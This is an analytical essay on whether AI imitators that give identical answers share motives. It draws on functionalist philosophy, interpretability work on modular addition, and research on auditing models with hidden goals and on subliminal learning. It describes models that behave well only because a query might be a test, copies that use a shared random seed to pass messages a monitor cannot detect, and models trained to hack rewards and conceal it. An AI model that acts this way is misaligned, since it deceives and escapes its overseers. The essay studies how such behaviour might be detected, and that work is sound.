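Two systems that match perfectly now can stop matching after further training, even if both receive exactly the same training, because a training step changes weights and not answers directly. For example, one small model multiplies its input by a single weight, w = 2, and another multiplies it by two weights in turn, a = 1 and b = 2. Both double every number, so they match on every query, but the same training step can change their answers by different amounts.

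Now the trainer shows both models the number 1 and tells them that the answer should have been 3. Ordinary training moves each weight by an amount proportional to the error, which is 1 here, and to how strongly that weight affects the answer. With a step size of 0.1 and a penalty of half the squared error,

w becomes 2 + 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 2.1
a becomes 1 + 0.1 × 1 × 2 = 1.2
b becomes 2 + 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 2.1

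The second model now multiplies its input by 1.2 × 2.1 = 2.52. Given the number 10, both models used to output 20, but now the first outputs 21 and the second 25.2. Neither model has motives, so a difference after training isn't enough to show a difference in motives. But motives could also cause such a difference, for instance if training happened to remove the suspicious model's belief that every query may be a test.

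An engineer can also edit a network directly, for instance by deleting a group of weights so that it needs less computation. In the second tiny model, she could set a to 0, and every answer would become 0. In a model with three weights, one of them a spare that didn't affect the answers, she could delete the spare and every answer would stay the same. She can't learn which weights are spare by comparing answers.

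Inspection can distinguish two imitators that give the same answers, without changing or querying either. An engineer might find a state in one that tracks whether anyone is likely to check the answer, and no such state in the other. This finding can affect the world even if the answers never differ. If a regulator banned the model with that state and allowed the sincere one, people would receive HCH's answers from only one of the two.

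### The next round of amplification

Developers who build an imitator by amplification and distillation use each model twice. The model first helps the human in the next round, where only its answers matter. If a suspicious model and a sincere one both match a tree four levels deep, Hugh gets the same help from either, so the data for the fifth round have the same probabilities.

Developers would probably also train the next model from the last one's weights, because this is cheaper than starting again. Training would then begin with a suspicious network in one case and a sincere one in the other, and both would have to learn harder answers from the same data. If the fifth round produced another perfect match, the suspicion could survive without affecting any answers, since the penalty would do nothing to remove it. If the match was imperfect, the two networks could make different mistakes,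 as the tiny models did after one step.

If each round started with a fresh network, nothing could carry over through the old weights. The new model could still become suspicious on its own, but it wouldn't inherit suspicion from its predecessor. This works only if the training answers are drawn independently, because a set of answers can contain a pattern that no single answer contains.

### A hundred copies of one imitator

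Suppose a hundred people each ask their own copy of an imitator whether to withdraw their savings from a bank. HCH would answer "withdraw" or "wait" with equal probability. The bank fails if 80 or more of them try to withdraw on the same day.

If the copies choose independently, the number that say A follows the same pattern as the number of heads in a hundred tosses of a fair coin. The chance of at least 80 is

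[C(100, 80) + C(100, 81) + … + C(100, 100)] / 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁰

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose which k copies say A. This is about one in 1.8 billion.

Computers usually calculate random choices from a starting number called a seed. If all the copies use the same seed and turn it into an answer in the same way, they all say A or all say B, so the chance that at least 80 say A is one half.

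Each copy says A with probability one half in both cases, so each matches HCH perfectly on the query it receives. The average number of withdrawals is also 50 in both cases, but the number varies more when the copies share a choice, and that variation is why the bank fails. Partial sharing is dangerous too. If each copy follows the shared choice half the time and makes its own choice otherwise, a shared A leads each copy to say A with probability 0.75. Averaged over both possible shared choices, the chance that at least 80 copies say A is about 7 per cent.

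The definition of a perfect match compares one query at a time, so it doesn't exclude this. To exclude it, we have to compare groups of answers. If separate runs of HCH are independent, the copies match HCH as a group when, for any queries q₁ to qₖ and any answers a₁ to aₖ,

M(a₁, …, aₖ | q₁, …, qₖ) = T(a₁ | q₁) · … · T(aₖ | qₖ)

If HCH always gave the same answer to the question about the bank, every copy would give that answer with or without a shared seed. This condition would then make no difference, and the danger would come from HCH itself.

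A shared seed may be an engineer's oversight, unrelated to motives, but copies that wanted to communicate could use one. Suppose two copies know each other's seed, and the first uses the shared coin toss to choose between A and B. The second gives the same answer as the first to signal "yes" and the opposite answer to signal "no". Each copy still says A half the time, so nobody could detect the message by studying one copy alone, but anyone who saw both answers could read it.

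### How wide a query should be

We could keep adding what we left out to the query, such as the rules, the notes and the questions that other copies receive. A big enough table could cover much of this, like Block's imagined robot, which looks up a response to everything it could see, hear and feel.

A lookup table fails to match only when the comparison includes the system's internals. If a query can be any physical intervention and an answer any physical effect, a match has to cover what happens when somebody cuts the system open, X-rays it or puts a probe into any part of it. An imitator of HCH would have to contain a billion people who react as the originals do, and it would have to take as long as they do. It would be nearly a duplicate of the tree. Most people would agree that a duplicate has the same motives, though someone who thinks that motives depend on history, as Lewis partly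 does, might not accept even that. But a distilled model could never match in this sense, so the claim that matching implies shared motives would not apply to any imitator that people want to build.

The claim that a perfect match guarantees shared motives depends on what counts as a query. If queries are only text, systems can match although their motives seem to differ, so the claim needs a further argument. If a query can be any physical intervention, the claim is close to trivial. Functionalists also have to choose where a system's boundary lies. *Troubles with Functionalism* describes their theory as tying mental states down only at the system's inputs and outputs, which it specifies without mental words, so moving the boundary changes which systems share a mental state.

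### The dispositional theorist's boundary

Someone who thinks, like Ryle, that a motive is a disposition can answer that we already limit the relevant circumstances when we call a glass brittle. We mean that it would break if somebody struck it in its present state. We don't call a rubber ball brittle just because it would break if somebody froze it first. Block makes a similar point about capacities. In some possible world, surgeons might have given Jimmy Carter a womb, but it doesn't follow that the actual Carter has the capacity to bear children.

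On this view, a query tests the imitator's dispositions as a blow tests whether a glass is fragile, while training or editing turns the imitator into a different system. The imitator should therefore match its target in every situation it could face with its weights unchanged, including new rules, long inputs and hostile conversations. If it does, the two have the same dispositions and so the same motives. The suspicious model, which would stop copying HCH only if somebody altered it, counts as sincere.

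Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, explains why it is hard to make such a rule precise. Suppose a cat crouches at a mousehole and no mouse appears. We might say its goal is to catch a mouse because it would catch one if one came out. But suppose that, if a mouse came out, the cat's owner would offer it salmon at that moment and it would forget the mouse. Until then, its goal would still be to catch a mouse. Philosophers who study dispositions met the same difficulty in C. B. Martin's example of a live wire attached to a machine that cuts off the power as soon as anything touches the wire.

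Lewis proposed repairing the account of dispositions by asking what would happen if the thing kept, for long enough, the inner property that underlies the disposition. This resembles the rule about unchanged weights. It helps with the cat and the wire, but not with every example. Lewis himself imagined a styrofoam dish that makes a noise when struck, and a man nearby who hates the noise so much that he would tear the dish apart. The dish would break if struck, even though it isn't fragile.

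One can try to exclude interference by adding that the result must follow unless an obstacle prevents it. Tugby objects that a full list of obstacles would have no end, and that defining an obstacle as whatever prevents the result makes the analysis trivial. Someone deciding how wide a query should be faces much the same problem. Tugby doesn't claim to have proved that no such analysis could work, but he suggests that having a goal may be a real property of a system that explains what it would do in various circumstances, rather than consisting in those facts.

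The perfect actor resembles the styrofoam dish. It answers every query as a sincere imitator would, but for a different reason. A dispositional theorist who wants to deny that the dish is fragile has to consider how its breaking comes about, and it would then be hard to justify ignoring how the actor's answers come about. If she accepts that the actor is sincere, she can be consistent only by accepting that the dish is fragile too.

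Her defence is stronger if the purpose is to predict what AI systems will do. *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux* argues that people who discuss the safety of goal-directed systems really care about a range of possible behaviours, some of them dangerous. For that purpose, two systems with the same dispositions raise the same worries, as long as nobody alters either of them.

### The causal-role theorist's boundary

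A causal-role theorist can accept that matching text doesn't settle whether motives are shared, without requiring the imitator to be a duplicate of HCH. She needs it to respond as HCH would to changes in whatever plays the part of a belief or a desire, but not to an X-ray.

Suppose Hugh believes he is taking part in a test. A colleague might change his mind by showing him a letter, and an engineer might make the corresponding change in a network by altering some numbers. These events have almost nothing physically in common, but they count as the same change because each removes a state that had the same causes and effects in the two systems. If Hugh's answers and other beliefs then stay the same, and so do the network's, the network has passed one part of the comparison. It can pass every other part despite differing from Hugh in weight, temperature and material.

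The comparison can include interventions on the inside of each system without becoming trivial, because systems made of different materials can still pass it. But someone has to establish which physical changes in one system correspond to which changes in the other before seeing the results, and this is much harder than comparing two pieces of text.

Researchers have begun to develop methods for this kind of comparison. The mouse example involves two different interventions: changing the probability of finding cheese on the right across all trials, so that the mouse can adapt, and moving the cheese in one trial after the mouse has settled on its rule. Kenton and colleagues use the results of such interventions to work out which parts of a system make decisions and what those decisions aim at. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes intervention tests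 to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from those with mechanisms that store and stabilise information about a goal.

### The boundary for a distilled model in use

People exchange text with a distilled model, and its weights usually stay fixed while they do. For this use, a query should include the conversation, any stored notes and any other input that can reach the model, up to the longest message the system accepts. The comparison should also cover groups of questions put to several copies. The operator can fix the delay before each reply so that timing carries no signal, and can ignore heat unless somebody outside can read it. This boundary is roughly the dispositional theorist's, and with it the transcript proof applies to the system people actually use.

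Comparing only queries and answers is not enough for a developer who plans to keep training the model or to use its weights in the next round of amplification, because she expects its internals to change. She can compare the model with HCH again after each change, or try to find out in advance whether its reasons for giving HCH's answers would persist.

Suppose a hospital asks her to train the imitator on a few thousand of the hospital's forms so that it uses the right headings. The training happens to weaken the state that represents a query as a possible test. A sincere imitator would go on giving HCH's medical advice under the new headings, but the suspicious one, which matched HCH just as perfectly before the training, would no longer have a reason to do so.

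## Trained networks that give the same answers by different methods

The hospital's two imitators are imaginary, but researchers have trained real networks on the same task and looked inside them to see whether they work the same way. The best-studied task is *modular addition*, which means adding two numbers and keeping only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. On a clock, the fixed number is 12. Nine hours after five o'clock is two o'clock, because 5 + 9 = 14, which leaves a remainder of 2. Many of the experiments use 59 instead of 12, which gives 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible queries, so a researcher can check a network on every one, as with the tic-tac-toe positions.

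### The Clock and the Pizza

In 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues reported in *The Clock and the Pizza* that networks trained on the same sums could learn either of two procedures. Both start by placing the numbers around a circle, so with twelve numbers, 9 sits at 270° and 5 at 150°.

- The Clock adds the angles. 270° + 150° = 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, the position of 2.
- The Pizza averages the two positions. The point halfway between 9 and 5 lies inside the circle in the direction of 210°. Doubling that angle gives 420°, and so 2 again.

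The averaged points fill a disc, which gives the Pizza procedure its name. The point halfway between 9 and 3 is the centre of the circle, which has no direction, so a Pizza network should give a weaker signal when its two inputs are far apart on the circle. Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the procedures apart.

Real networks reduce the problem by using several circles at once, each with the numbers in a different order. On a circle of frequency f, the number a sits at an angle of 360° × f × a/59. In an idealised version of such a network, each possible answer k to the sum a + b gets the score

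score(k) = Σ cos(2πf · (k − a − b)/59)

with the sum running over the frequencies. The right answer gets 1 from every circle. With the single frequency 1, an answer that is one too high gets 0.994, which is hardly any lower. With the frequencies 1, 17 and 27, the same wrong answer gets −0.21 and the right one gets 3.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, worked out how many circles, each with its own frequency, are enough. By their formula, with 59 numbers, five frequencies picked at random give at least a 90 per cent chance that the right answer beats every wrong one by more than 0.5. With 5,900 numbers, nine are enough.

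McCracken and colleagues argued that the Clock and the Pizza are two ways of carrying out the same abstract procedure, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, a method of identifying a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7, it must be 3, 10, 17 or one of ten others. If it also leaves 10 when divided by 13, it can only be 10. In the networks, each neuron responds to answers that lie close together on one circle, and the right answer is the one the neurons' responses have in common. They call the procedure approximate because it also works for prime numbers such as 59. They compare the Clock and the Pizza to two programs that explore a maze of links in the same order but store their lists in different formats.

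Seven months later, several of the same researchers denied that there were two procedures. For *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong's team had published, and recorded how a group of first-layer neurons in each responded to all 3,481 sums. In both networks, two numbers per sum captured more than 99 per cent of the variation in the responses, and the sums formed the disc expected from a Pizza, so the supposed Clock was averaging positions too.

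They also trained hundreds of networks and compared which sums made the neurons respond most strongly. On a scale where 0 means no difference, the Clock and Pizza designs differed by about 0.02. A simpler design that adds the two inputs differed from them by 0.10 to 0.12. Only a design that lays the codes for the two inputs end to end differed substantially from the rest. Describing its neurons took four numbers per sum, and the sums formed a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Adding those four numbers in pairs flattens the torus into the disc, so the researchers consider even this design related to the others.

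This is good evidence against the original example because it comes from the original networks. But it relies on a simplified model of neurons, though one that fits these networks well, and it covers only modular addition. Some of the researchers also helped propose the unifying account.

The number of methods depends on how finely one describes them. No two of the networks have the same weights, so at that level each has its own method. Judged by the shape that the first layer produces, the Clock and Pizza designs share a method and the end-to-end design has another. Judged by the abstract remainder procedure, they all share one. Causal-role functionalists face the same problem when they compare motives. Measuring a network can show which descriptions are true of it, but not which description counts as *the* method.

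Whether the networks match also depends on what counts as an answer. Any two networks that get every sum right match perfectly if the answer is just the number with the highest score, but they may not match if it includes the probabilities. The scores in the Clock and Pizza designs depend on how far apart the inputs are, while those in the end-to-end design hardly do.

Small language models give similar results on a less tidy task, working out which sense of an ambiguous word is meant. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) compares copies that started from different random weights and concludes that one ability may rest on different mechanisms, even in models with the same design and the same training text in the same order.

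### From memorising to computing

A single network can also change its method. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a network of about 200,000 weights to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, a task with 12,769 possible queries. The network soon got nearly all the sums in its training set right but failed on the ones the researchers had held back. Much later, its errors on the held-back sums suddenly fell almost to zero, a change researchers call *grokking*. When Nanda and colleagues examined the trained network, they found that it turned the numbers into rotations of a circle, a method others later named the Clock.

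The early network and the late one gave almost the same answers on the training sums. Testing them on unseen sums immediately showed the difference, as changing the rules does with the two tic-tac-toe players. Later disputes concern what a network computes once it has stopped memorising, and do not challenge the order of events that Nanda and colleagues described. Researchers in this field usually penalise large weights, which encourages the shift away from memorising.

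It is harder to tell which method a network uses for chess than for addition. It might choose a good move by working out what could follow, or by recalling what strong players did in similar positions. Researchers who trained a language model on records of chess games found indirect evidence that it kept track of the board. Another team trained a model on the board game Othello and found a representation of the board inside it. When they edited that representation, the model's predictions of the next move changed to fit the edited board, so it wasn't only repeating common sequences of moves.

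However, a player can keep track of the board and still move by habit, without looking ahead. To show that a chess network looks ahead, a researcher would have to find an internal state that represents a later move, edit it, and see the present move change as it would if the network were planning. In the Othello experiment, researchers edited only the representation of the present position, so the result leaves open whether the network looks ahead.

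### Language models as lookup tables

*The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs*, an unfinished 2026 draft, proposes that a large language model (LLM) succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contain sufficiently similar tasks. The draft's example is "chmess", chess with slightly altered rules. A typical person might be a little worse at chmess than at chess, but the theory predicts that an LLM will be far worse, because its skill comes so much from imitation. A model can still do a rare task if it can split it into common ones. For example, few people have ever asked for the product of 132 and 832 together with the capital of Bolivia, but each is an ordinary request on its own.

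The theory is hard to test without a definition of "sufficiently similar" tasks, because its defender can explain any success by pointing to some resemblance in the training data. In one older experiment that tried to check, researchers gave a language model extra training on technical text. It then solved about half of a set of difficult mathematics problems. They searched its training data for the 100 problems it did best on and found no trace of them. The model also did no worse when they changed the wording and numbers. This is evidence against simple recall of stored answers, though the researchers didn't look inside the model to see what it did instead.

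A more detailed version of the idea, from early 2026, describes a language model as an enormous collection of short circuits that share the same weights. Each circuit can do only a few calculation steps, because the network has only about a hundred layers, and the model does longer tasks by chaining circuits together. The proposer thought this explained why models can be so capable without pursuing goals relentlessly. When models cheat on a task, their cheating tends to look like one more thing to try, and they rarely hide it or fit it into a larger plan. He concluded that developers might make a model safe by finding the bad circuits and removing them one at a time. His guess, which he called extremely speculative, was that a model with a trillion weights holds fewer than a quadrillion circuits.

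If this were right, a language model would resemble the shortcut network that reaches HCH's answers by thousands of separate tricks, and a search for a single state that plays the role of wanting something would usually fail. But the replies weaken the argument in several places:

- The proposer thought that a model must squeeze its reasoning through the words it writes, at about ten bits a word. Critics pointed out that a model can also consult its own internal states from earlier in the text, which hold far more.
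- Short circuits can combine into a program of any kind, as simple logic gates do in a computer, so shallow parts don't imply a shallow whole. People's separate thoughts are fairly crude too.
- The modular-addition circuit that Nanda and colleagues found is also shallow, since it sits in a network with a single layer of attention, and yet it computes a general rule.

The modular addition example seems to show decisively that "shallow" and "memorised" are not the same thing. The argument about combining circuits shows only what is possible, not how much of a given model's behaviour comes from general rules. The proposer acknowledged that models that write out long chains of reasoning complicate the issue.

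### Searching for a planted goal

The experiments on hidden goals and preferences use language models, and none included two models whose answers to open-ended queries matched perfectly. The experiments show how goals and answers are related in models that people can train.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the way its trainers scored it, and then trained it to conceal this objective. They asked four teams who didn't know the objective to investigate the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found it.

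People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built a version that a program can play repeatedly. They trained 56 copies of one open model, Llama 3.3 70B, giving each of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, to four copies. Two of the four learned the behaviour from sample conversations and two from invented documents that described it, and the researchers used two methods to train the copies not to confess. An investigating program, itself a language model, examined each copy 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of every run. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

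With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent. With that tool, a helper model wrote many opening passages, and the model under investigation continued them as plain text, outside the usual conversation format. Success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the copies, averaging 51.3 per cent across the tools for the easiest kind of copy and 22.2 per cent for the hardest.

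One model gave only praise to researchers from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and normal feedback to everybody else. The investigator rarely noticed this by talking to the model. When the investigator had the model write the *user's* side of conversations, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. With that clue, the investigator found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one copy and 14 of 16 on another. Most users can't send this kind of query, so a tester who compared models only on normal conversations would not have tried it. To pass this test as well, a perfect actor would have to invent the same users as an innocent model.

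Tools that read or alter a model's internal activity did less well. On a copy that was biased against regulating AI, one of them raised the investigator's successes from 1 of 16 runs to 8, but two tools that only prompted the model raised them to 15. Another tool, which pushed the models' internal states towards honesty, cut the overall success rate to 22.3 per cent because the models often admitted to faults they didn't have, which misled the investigator.

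The results suggest that the tools for looking inside a model were unreliable in early 2026, but they do not show that questions are generally better than inspection for finding motives. All 56 models behaved differently from the model they started as, so a questioner had something to find, which would not be true of a perfect actor. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that narrow training of this kind may leave traces that make a behaviour easier to detect than one that develops more diffusely.

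### Preferences that pass through lists of numbers

In distillation, the student model can pick up traits that are unrelated to the content of the teacher's answers. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues told a language model, the teacher, that it loved owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They threw out every reply that contained anything but numbers and trained a second copy of the model, the student, on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named owls much more often than it had before the training. Cloud and colleagues called the effect *subliminal learning* and found it only when the teacher and the student came from the same base model.

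Their mathematical explanation assumes that both models start with the same weights, and one can put it roughly as follows. Suppose the teacher has since moved by a small amount d. On some input, the two models' outputs then differ by about J·d, where J records how strongly each weight affects the output. A training step of size η that reduces the squared difference moves the student by η·Jᵀ·J·d. The part of this movement that lies in the direction of d is proportional to

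dᵀ · (η · Jᵀ · J · d) = η · |J·d|²

which can't be negative. The step therefore moves the student towards the teacher or not at all, and the topic of the input doesn't matter. The argument doesn't apply to a student with different starting weights, because d no longer describes the difference between the two models.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Most experiments on it use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which saves computation by freezing a model's weights and training a small add-on. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and that it depended on the standing instructions the student received. One student named wolves in 50.4 per cent of its replies when given the same instructions as in training and 12.9 per cent when given none, compared with 8.9 per cent for the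 untrained model.

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, reject the conclusion that LoRA is responsible. They agree that full training on 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher had almost no effect. The student named cats 3 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent with a rank-1 LoRA add-on. But penalising the size of the add-on's weights also strengthened the effect, as did using more distinct lists. They think that constraints on training favour simple changes to a model, and that a general liking for cats may be a simple way to account for the numbers. This seems the better explanation, because it also covers cases where the rank stays the same. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) also reports the effect without LoRA, though it finds that the original method doesn't work reliably for all preferences and models.

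The evidence only partly supports the condition that teacher and student share a base model. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied what small teacher and student models had in common. They counted the students that were more likely to name their teacher's preferred animal than any student in a comparison group whose teachers had no special preference.

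| What teacher and student shared | Students above the whole comparison group | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the training text | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of the training text, but not the starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Neither design nor training text (Pythia and OLMo models) | 14% | 2.5 points |

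The figures in the bottom rows are also well above chance, so a shared base model isn't necessary, but the effect is much weaker without one. Abilities follow a similar pattern. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student trained on a teacher's answers to unrelated instructions became 16.8 percentage points better at counting letters, a skill the researchers had taught only to the teacher. A student from a different model family scored 9.5 per cent, while its comparison model scored 9.3.

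Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trace the effect to a single direction in the models' internal activity in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. Telling the teacher to love an animal shifts its activity in that direction, and training shifts the student's activity in nearly the same one. They could predict which preferences would pass on by adding the direction to an untrained model. Adding it had no effect for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, and students didn't acquire those preferences.

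It is less clear that the student acquires a motive. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that tests like the one with owls can't show whether a student prefers owls or whether the idea of an owl just comes up more readily. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students often pick up related traits as well as the teacher's own, which fits either reading. A test that could decide between them would have to show whether the student gives something up for owls, or at least whether the preference affects its choices and not only its words.

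A teacher can pass on its preference only if its lists of numbers differ from those of a model without that preference. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn with the same frequencies. In three small Pythia models, this kept 40 to 92 per cent of the effect, so much of the signal lay in how often the biased teacher wrote each number. In larger models it kept only 5 to 36 per cent, so most of the signal lay in the order of the numbers or their relation to the prompt.

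If a suspicious imitator of HCH matched a sincere one perfectly and its answers were drawn independently, it could not pass on its suspicion in this way. If the match were only approximate, the suspicion might slightly affect the answers, and a student with the same starting weights as the imitator would be the most likely to pick it up.

### The same training with different results

The two tiny models that doubled every number gave different answers after one identical training step. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) reports a similar result in language models. It compares two versions of one model, labelled "web" and "safety", which differed in the last stretch of their pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. The researchers then rewarded both versions for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 1,000. Both learned this about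 equally well, improving along nearly the same path from almost zero to 59.4 and 58.7 per cent correct.

The training had nothing to do with refusing requests, but both versions refused less often afterwards. The web version's refusal rate fell by 16.9 percentage points and the safety version's by 6.1. The same pattern appeared with a second arithmetic task and with a different training method that rewarded helpfulness. The two versions learned the task equally well, so testing only their arithmetic would not have revealed the difference.

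The effect of training also depends on which layers it changes. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) looks at models that learn to give unsafe medical advice. When training could change the whole network, the rate of unsafe medical answers predicted the rate of unsafe answers about home repairs, and the same linear relationship held across model families and sizes. When the researchers trained only the last three layers, a model could learn to give unsafe medical advice without becoming unsafe on home repairs. Two models could therefore give similar answers to medical questions and very different answers about home repairs.

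A developer may be able to choose training whose effects last. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports that models can apply a behaviour more widely when trained on the reason for it as well as on examples. How well a behaviour survived later training also depended on how the model first learned it. This somewhat supports the idea that a sincere imitator would keep HCH's standards through further training better than one that only learned to produce the answers. However, the evidence comes partly from toy models, and training on a stated reason doesn't guarantee that the model acts for that reason.

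As with the tiny models, the divergence needn't reflect different motives. The web and safety versions may have differed only in how firmly the same habit of refusing was fixed in their weights. They were similar but not identical before the arithmetic training, so a thorough enough comparison of their answers at that point might have revealed the difference.
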